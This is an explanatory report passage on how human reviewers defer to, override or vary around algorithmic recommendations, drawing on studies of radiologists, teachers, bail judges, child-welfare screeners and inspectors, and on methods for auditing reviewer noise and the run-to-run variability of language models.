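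When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair grade was 22 percent larger in the algorithm group. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points away, so both groups corrected only about half of an obvious error.

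When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The estimate was imprecise, though, so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades. If reviewers of benefit claims behave the same way, they will be slowest to correct an algorithm when it wrongly recommends refusal.

Every teacher saw a recommended grade, so the experiment shows the effect of calling it algorithmic but not how much the 5 itself influenced them. The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh grades from an algorithm because they thought it was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios.

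Reduced effort is another possible cause of deference. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The physicians who read ultrasounds took 23 seconds per image with AI and 40 without it. Faster reading helps when the AI is right, but it may leave less time to notice its errors. But the radiologists who read chest X-rays took slightly longer with AI.

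Deference does more harm when the reviewer is skilled. In the mammogram study, the AI was right in about two-thirds of its disagreements with junior residents, but in only 55 percent of its disagreements with consultants. Pauling and colleagues found 86 instances where at least five of the seven radiologists had initially disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. An office that encourages such experts to follow the algorithm will get more agreement but lose some of their best corrections.

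### Scoring the algorithm's mistakes separately

An auditor can detect shared deference by scoring reviewers separately on the cases the algorithm got right and the cases it got wrong. This requires an answer key. It also requires a randomly assigned group of reviewers who don't see the algorithm's output, because some cases are hard for both people and algorithms, and reviewers may get those wrong without deferring.

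In the invented audit below, the algorithm is wrong on 20 of 100 files. Reviewers who can't see its output decide 80 percent of files correctly, whether or not the algorithm is right. Reviewers who can see it decide 95 percent of files correctly when the algorithm is right and 10 percent when it is wrong. Within each of these two sets of files, reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| | Algorithm right (80 files) | Algorithm wrong (20 files) | All files |
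|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree, output hidden | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Pairs that disagree, output shown | 9.5% | 18% | 11.2% |
| Correct decisions, output hidden | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions, output shown | 95% | 10% | 78% |

A reviewer who can see the output gets only 2 of the 20 difficult files right, compared with 16 for one who can't. The office has therefore nearly lost the safeguard it employs reviewers to provide. The last column still looks like a success because showing the output cuts disagreement by almost two-thirds and barely changes overall accuracy.

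A wrong output can also make reviewers disagree more. If all reviewers would have decided a file correctly on their own but half follow the wrong output, the chance that two of them disagree rises from zero to 50 percent. If 90 percent follow it, the chance is only 18 percent, and almost all agreement is on the wrong answer. This would explain why poor advice had mixed effects on consistency in the pilot study on reoffending. An auditor therefore can't infer deference from agreement alone and has to count how many wrong outputs reviewers corrected.

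Averages can hide other effects too. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 257 medical students. Explaining the AI's advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 80 percent of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 2.5 points. A hospital that looked only at that average might adopt explanations without noticing that they made its doctors worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

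The main practical difficulty is finding enough of the algorithm's mistakes. If the algorithm is wrong as often as the ultrasound tool, a random sample of 100 files will contain about 12 wrong outputs. The auditor can include extra files with known errors and weight the results, or plant wrong outputs in test files as Goulas and colleagues did. Planted errors should be kept out of the live queue, where a missed one could harm a claimant. The auditor should report counts for each set of files, because kappa depends on the override rate, which ought to be much higher where the algorithm was wrong.

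### Noise in the answer key

The answer key usually comes from people, so it contains noise too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment for a creditor when the person who supposedly owes the money doesn't respond. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

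The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence from the court file. They tested it on 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate (5.3 percentage points) and 25.9 percent faster. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some, making mistakes that unaided students would have avoided. Few cases had more than one reviewer in each group, so the experiment is better evidence about accuracy than about agreement between reviewers.

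To judge accuracy, the researchers needed to know which cases met the requirements. Law student research assistants trained by a lawyer spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. They followed written guidelines that the team had developed with judges and court attorneys, but they still disagreed.

| Requirement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor's address | 95% | 0.77 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 97% | 0.65 |
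| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 0.61 |
| Date of last payment and time limit | 88% | 0.60 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 92% | 0.50 |

The annotators found that every case met two further requirements, which leaves kappa undefined for those two. Worledge and colleagues thought the agreement could be better, so they had three annotators judge each case and took the majority answer.

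How much this helps depends on why the annotators disagreed. On the date of last payment, two annotators disagreed in 12 percent of cases. If the annotators made occasional, independent slips, each was wrong in about 6 percent of cases, and the majority of three was wrong in only about 1 percent. If instead 24 percent of cases were so unclear that annotators were effectively tossing a coin, two of them would still disagree in 12 percent of cases, but the majority would also be wrong in 12 percent. By this answer key, the assistant was wrong about the date of last payment in 13 percent of cases, but some of those apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

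Errors in the answer key most distort the part of the audit that covers the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose the algorithm is wrong on 10 of 100 files, and the key is wrong on 5 of the files where the algorithm is right. The auditor will count 15 algorithm mistakes, and a reviewer who correctly accepts those 5 outputs will appear to have deferred to 5 errors.

An auditor can check whether the conclusions hold with a different answer key. Agarwal and colleagues tried several ways of combining expert opinions on their chest X-rays, including a lower threshold for calling a disease present. Some of the resulting keys differed from the original in as many as 11 percent of cases, but the main results held. The auditor can also repeat the analysis with only the cases on which all the annotators agreed, though that leaves out the hard cases where reviewers may be most useful.

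### Systems that change their answers

Kahneman and Sibony could assume that the same input would produce the same output when they recommended algorithms as a remedy for noise. This still holds for a fixed scoring formula, but often not for a language model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researcher ran each legal task 1,000 times with settings chosen to make the answers as consistent as possible.

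On multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, the models were 97 to 100 percent consistent. On complex tasks that required applying the law to new facts, they were 17 to 61 percent consistent. The best model overall reached 57 percent on these tasks. In these figures, answers count as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion match, so the models probably reached the same verdict more often than that. Newer models may also be more consistent.

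Short answers vary less. In *Beyond accuracy*, GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics five times with the same setup. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.8 percent of the questions, and 5.4 percent changed topic at least once across the five runs.

Changes to the instructions had a much larger effect. Eight versions of the setup were all between 68 and 70 percent accurate, but 24.3 percent of the questions received different topics depending on the version. A rule that sent low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have sent 0.9 percent of all answers under one version and 41 percent under another. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore determine whether a person sees a case.

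Versions can agree with each other and still be wrong, just as reviewers can. All eight versions gave the same topic for about three-quarters of the questions. The human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of these, about one in five. Some of the human codes may be wrong, but an office that treated unanimous answers as correct would still miss any mistakes the versions shared.

An audit of people who review a language model's output also has to test how much that output varies between runs. Giving every reviewer the same saved output isolates the differences between reviewers but hides the differences between runs. If two runs would give opposite recommendations on 10 percent of files, and reviewers accept whatever they see, an audit that uses one saved run will find no noise. But 10 percent of claimants could get a different decision if the office ran the model again.

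To test whether noise in the system's output affects claimants, the auditor first runs each frozen file through the system several times with the office's normal settings and calculates how often two runs disagree. Where runs differ, the auditor shows one output to a random half of the reviewers and the other output to the rest. If the two groups' decisions differ, the noise is reaching claimants; if their decisions are mostly the same, reviewers are filtering it out.

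This matters for the assistant for debt cases, which runs on GPT-4.1, one of the four models in the legal test. The assistant divides each case into small questions and has to quote evidence from the file, which should make its answers more consistent than those of a model that answers one broad question. Only repeated runs on the same court files would show how consistent they are.

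## Overrides of algorithms in courts, child welfare and hiring

The experiments on radiologists, teachers and law students used test cases. Courts, child welfare agencies and employers have records of what reviewers did when a deployed algorithm advised them on decisions about real people. These records are direct evidence, but they contain only one reviewer's decision on each case, so researchers have to infer inconsistency from patterns across many cases.

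### Bail judges and their risk reports

The most thorough study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), is about bail judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

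For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The report listed the facts behind the scores, such as earlier arrests. It also included facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a detailed description of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

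### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

Judges may override a recommendation because they want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did, or because they think the risk score for a particular defendant is wrong. Only the second kind of override tests a judge's skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

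Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5 percent. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Ten of those 70 committed misconduct. The judge detained the other 10, so it is unknown how they would have behaved. If 2 of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent, and the judge did worse. If 7 would have, the algorithm's rate is 17 out of 80, or about 21 percent, and the judge did better.

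Angelova and colleagues filled this gap with a three-step method that uses the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place.

1. Take everyone with a risk score at or below some cutoff. Judges released different shares of this group. Plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, draw a straight line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the whole group.
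2. Repeat this for cutoffs across the range of the judges' release rates and join up the results. The resulting curve shows the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate, and each judge lies above or below it.
3. Estimate the share of judges who are truly above the curve. A judge with few cases may be there by bad luck, so this step uses a statistical correction for chance.

The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5 percent of defendants, and their estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for all defendants. The judges released 83 percent, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct, about two points more than under the algorithm at a similar release rate.

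### What the overrides achieved

In the full calculation, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. The journal version, published in 2025, reports the same shares. Angelova and colleagues calculated that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

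They also compared the judges' decisions with releasing defendants at random. Under random release, the misconduct rate of those released should match that of all defendants, 14.7 percent, however many are released. By this standard, 69 percent of the judges did worse than chance. This is the study's most quoted result but one of its least precise. The estimate has a standard error of 14.1 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 97 percent.

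The comparison with chance implies that the people judges detained were safer, on average, than those they released. If 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct, and 14.7 percent of all defendants would have if released, then only about 9 percent of the detained would have. But the 14.7 percent figure has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more secure than the finding that most did worse than chance.

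Releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct among released defendants but increase the total, because more defendants would be released. About 15 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct, compared with about 13 under the judges' decisions.

The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm are a real counterpart to the hypothetical expert in an office of random reviewers. A court would have trouble identifying them from their personnel files. How often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't predict skill, and neither did experience, gender, race, political affiliation or a law degree. The one exception was police experience, as former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

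### Separating information from noise

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues compared them with a model of the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. They first classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90 percent probability of being worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. A judge with an 85 percent probability of being worse would still count as high-skill. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the low-skill judges had 3.5 points more.

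For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict release decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. They then calculated how much misconduct there would have been if each judge had released their usual number of defendants, choosing those with the highest predicted chance of release.

The models of the two groups produced almost identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. Both groups therefore used the recorded facts in much the same way, and their results differed because of how they departed from that routine. High-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had useful private information. Low-skill judges did worse than their model, and their departures from the routine accounted for 2.8 of their 3.5 extra points of misconduct. Their routine use of the recorded facts explained only the other 0.7. Kleinberg and colleagues found something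 similar in a 2018 study of bail. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a model that predicted those judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

Part of the contrast between the groups comes from how the researchers formed them. They sorted judges by results, so the low-skill group will include some who were merely unlucky, and their results look the same as those of judges who departed from routine in harmful ways. Luck can't explain all of the contrast, because the differences between judges lasted. Among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first and second halves of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64, after adjusting for chance.

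The risk reports give some clues to how the low-skill judges made decisions. They were less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though such factors do predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding on cash bail, and less on demographic facts, especially race.

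#### Reactions to a shocking case

The study comes closest to measuring occasion noise when it tests how judges react to alarming news that has no bearing on the next defendant. Sometimes a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such crimes are rare, and usually a different judge had released that person, so the case provides almost no evidence about the risk posed by other defendants.

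Over the next four shifts, judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower than before. By the fourth shift, they were back to normal. The extra detentions were mostly of people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Release rates dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. At least one defendant in 20 therefore got a different decision because of a crime someone else committed.

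Angelova and colleagues attribute the reaction to the low-skill judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points while high-skill judges' rose by 0.2. That is plausible, but each figure has a standard error of 2.2, so if the two estimates are independent, the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The misconduct rate hardly changed after a shocking case, which suggests the extra detentions weren't well chosen, although that estimate is also imprecise.

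#### Inconsistency without repeated cases

Angelova and colleagues conclude that low-skill judges add "noise and inconsistency" when they try to use private information. This is an inference, because the study didn't have two judges decide the same defendant's case or show any judge the same report twice.

A perfectly consistent judge can still do worse than a model of his or her decisions. Suppose a judge always detains defendants who have a certain tattoo, which has nothing to do with misconduct. The model has no data on tattoos, so these detentions look like random departures from the judge's routine. A noise audit with repeated cases would show that the judge makes the same decision every time. If the other judges shared the prejudice, the audit would find only bias and no noise. The bail study shows that most of the judges' departures from the algorithm were unhelpful, but it can't divide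 them into level noise, pattern noise, occasion noise and shared error.

### Objections to the bail study

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges looked unskilled only because they had other aims. A judge who cares most about violent crime, for example, might accept more missed court dates and so do badly on a measure that counts both. They found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. To test whether judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness, they compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results.

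The other main objection is to the extrapolation in the first step, which predicts what would happen at a release rate of 100 percent from judges who mostly released fewer people. The results depend heavily on this prediction. Without using the rota, and assuming only that detained defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, the researchers could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. In a more cautious version of their method, they extrapolated only to the release rate of the most lenient judge in each group and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants.

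| Version of the analysis | Judges who did worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% |
| Misconduct weighted by social cost | 91% |
| Extrapolation only to the most lenient judge | at least 87% |
| Different correction for chance | 92% |
| Separate analyses by race, age, education or charge | at least 74% |
| Comparison with a machine-learning algorithm | 95% |

These checks make the main result hard to dismiss, but they can't rule out every other aim a judge might have, because they rely on recorded facts. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that a child has someone at home will look like a poor forecaster, though the law didn't allow that reason anyway.

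High-skill judges were also 13 points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial, 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, and 10 points less likely to set cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, the high-skill judges may have made the people they released less dangerous, rather than being better at predicting who was dangerous. A court would want to know which, because getting other judges to use a helpful condition is far easier than teaching them better judgment.

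### Judges who follow recommendations to different degrees

In the bail study, judges with the same information differed in how well they used it. Judges can also differ in how far they follow a recommendation, as they did in Kentucky. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require cash bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the main change was the recommendation.

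*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Decisions not to require cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the new law made them look. The 2025 version of the paper accounts for this and estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

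The effect on releases was smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Albright suggests that judges became more lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The best evidence comes from defendants who had no risk factors and faced only a minor charge. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so the policy gave them no new information, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points. Reviewers may therefore follow an algorithm, or stop following it, for reasons unrelated to the case.

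Elections seem to have a similar influence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A defendant's chances of release therefore depended partly on how close the hearing was to an election.

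#### Racial gaps among defendants with identical scores

Kentucky's recommendation was the same for all defendants with the same score, but Albright's 2024 draft found that it helped white defendants more. It increased the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the recommendation was introduced, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid cash bail. The 2025 version focuses on the recommendation's average effect and no longer reports this comparison among its results.

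Most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Judge A has 90 white defendants and 10 Black ones, and the recommendation raises the rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points for both groups. Judge B has 40 white defendants and 60 Black ones, and the recommendation raises the rate by 5 points for both. Neither judge treats anyone differently by race. But across the two courts, white defendants gain about 15 points on average and Black defendants gain about 7.

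In an ordinary noise audit, the difference between these two judges would count as level noise. Even though it isn't aimed at anyone, it becomes a racial disparity when judges with different habits serve different populations. An auditor who finds differences in override rates should therefore check who appears before the reviewers who override most.

The reason for the pattern in Kentucky is unclear. Judges there work in particular counties and don't get cases at random from across the state. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants lost its statistical significance when Albright controlled for whether the county was rural. Judges in cities, where more of the state's Black defendants live, may have responded less because of local politics or experience.

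### Child welfare screeners

Evidence from child welfare is more favourable to human reviewers. Screeners at a child abuse hotline decide whether a call justifies sending a social worker to the home, and in some places an algorithm gives them a risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners overrode the algorithm more often when the score on their screen was wrong.

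This is the pattern an organisation hopes for, and it means the screeners' overrides contained information about the algorithm's errors. It doesn't contradict the bail study, because overrides can be more common where the algorithm is wrong and still do harm overall if reviewers also reverse many correct outputs. It also doesn't show that the screeners agreed with one another. If half of them catch nearly every wrong score and the other half catch none, overrides will still be more common on wrong scores, but a child's safety will depend on which screener takes the call.

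#### Estimating consistency from one decision per case

An agency usually has only one screener's decision on each call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find the kinds of call on which screeners probably agree. The researchers train a model to predict screeners' past decisions from the recorded facts. When the model is nearly certain that a call would or would not be investigated, they estimate how much each screener's past decisions influenced that prediction. If many screeners contributed to it, they infer that screeners handle such calls consistently. If only one or two did, the prediction may only reflect those screeners' habits, as could happen with calls taken on the night shift.

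If nearly all calls with particular recorded facts lead to the same yes/no decision, screeners can't disagree about them often. Suppose that 95 percent of these calls lead to an investigation, and that all screeners get a similar mix of them. Two screeners who judged the same call would then disagree at most 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 of the time, or 9.5 percent.

When only half of such calls lead to an investigation, the same formula puts disagreement anywhere between 0 and 50 percent. The screeners may be deciding almost at random, or they may agree perfectly because half of the callers described something alarming that the database doesn't record. The method can therefore identify where screeners probably agree, but it can't measure noise in the difficult cases, where an agency most needs to know about it.

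De-Arteaga and colleagues instead wanted to use the estimates to improve the algorithm. Hotline algorithms typically predict whether a child will later be removed from home, but a child can be in danger without being removed, because the agency may be able to help the family in other ways. The researchers found calls that screeners treated as high-risk but that models of removal did not rate as high-risk. They trained a new model on screeners' decisions where these seemed consistent and on recorded outcomes elsewhere, and it was significantly more precise on such calls.

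If a screener investigates a call despite its low score, and social workers help the family without removing the child, an evaluation based on removals will count the override as a mistake. The bail study is less exposed to this problem because the law gave judges a narrow aim that the researchers could measure.

The weakness of the approach is its assumption that consistent decisions are correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. They suggest checking whether the apparently consistent decisions differ between demographic groups, but don't consider this check conclusive. An agency that skipped it could build its screeners' shared prejudices into the algorithm meant to correct them.

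### Hiring managers and restaurant inspectors

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines what happens when managers can reject the recommendation of a hiring algorithm or test. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates made worse hires overall.

This connects level noise with results, since managers who differ in how often they override also differ in whom they hire. The finding doesn't show that every manager who overrides often is a bad judge of people, because it is about averages, and the comparison is fair only if those managers have applicants as good as everyone else's. The bail study also found no significant link between how often judges overrode and how well they did. Override rates may therefore be a useful warning sign only in some workplaces.

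Reviewers can also override at similar rates without improving the results. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes a city department that gave its inspectors lists of restaurants to visit. The restaurants picked by the algorithms had over 50 percent more violations than those the inspectors would have chosen, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own. They didn't make up for this by travelling less, catching more serious violations or dealing with more overdue inspections. Inspectors differed little in how far they followed the lists, so comparing their override rates would not have revealed the problem.

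### How far the bail result applies to other courts

Findings from other courts are more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The best-designed study they describe is a trial of 1,891 cases in which researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see a risk assessment. When judges saw one, they followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates, measured by later offending, were no different from those in cases without one.

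In that trial, the algorithm's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions, mainly because the algorithm recommended cash bail too often. The bail study found nearly the opposite, possibly because it examined a different algorithm. When an algorithm makes many mistakes, a reviewer has more chances to correct one and fewer chances to override a correct recommendation. The finding that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm comes from one city and one risk score, so other courts can't assume it applies to them.

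Different methods also produce different estimates of how many judges err. Rambachan (2024), discussed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, analysed the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Making systematic mistakes is a stricter criterion for error than being less accurate than an algorithm, and the estimate is a minimum, so the true share could be much higher.

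Some research suggests that pattern noise or bias helps explain why judges override algorithms. In Virginia, an algorithm recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Age, employment, marital status and race predicted when judges would depart from its advice, and Black offenders got longer sentences as a result. The algorithm also influenced sentences less over time, whereas people who worry about automation bias would expect its influence to grow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider research on why judges override, and why some do it better than others, to be at an early stage.

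### Whether anyone has published a noise audit of these reviewers

None of these studies of deployed algorithms is a noise audit, because none gave the same case to two reviewers or to one reviewer twice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't describe any such audit of judges who use a risk algorithm, but they mainly reviewed English-language research on criminal justice from 2010 to 2025 and didn't search exhaustively. They may have missed an audit published by a court, and one by a child welfare agency, an employer or a benefit office would have been outside their scope.

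Such audits are rare partly because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, getting several experts to assess each case often requires an expensive panel. The court in the bail study could run an audit more cheaply than most because its judges already decide from a short written report before they see the defendant. An auditor could give several judges the same reports from closed cases, including the risk scores, and count how often they disagree. Two judges who each override 18 percent of recommendations, the average rate, could differ on anywhere from none to 36 percent of them.
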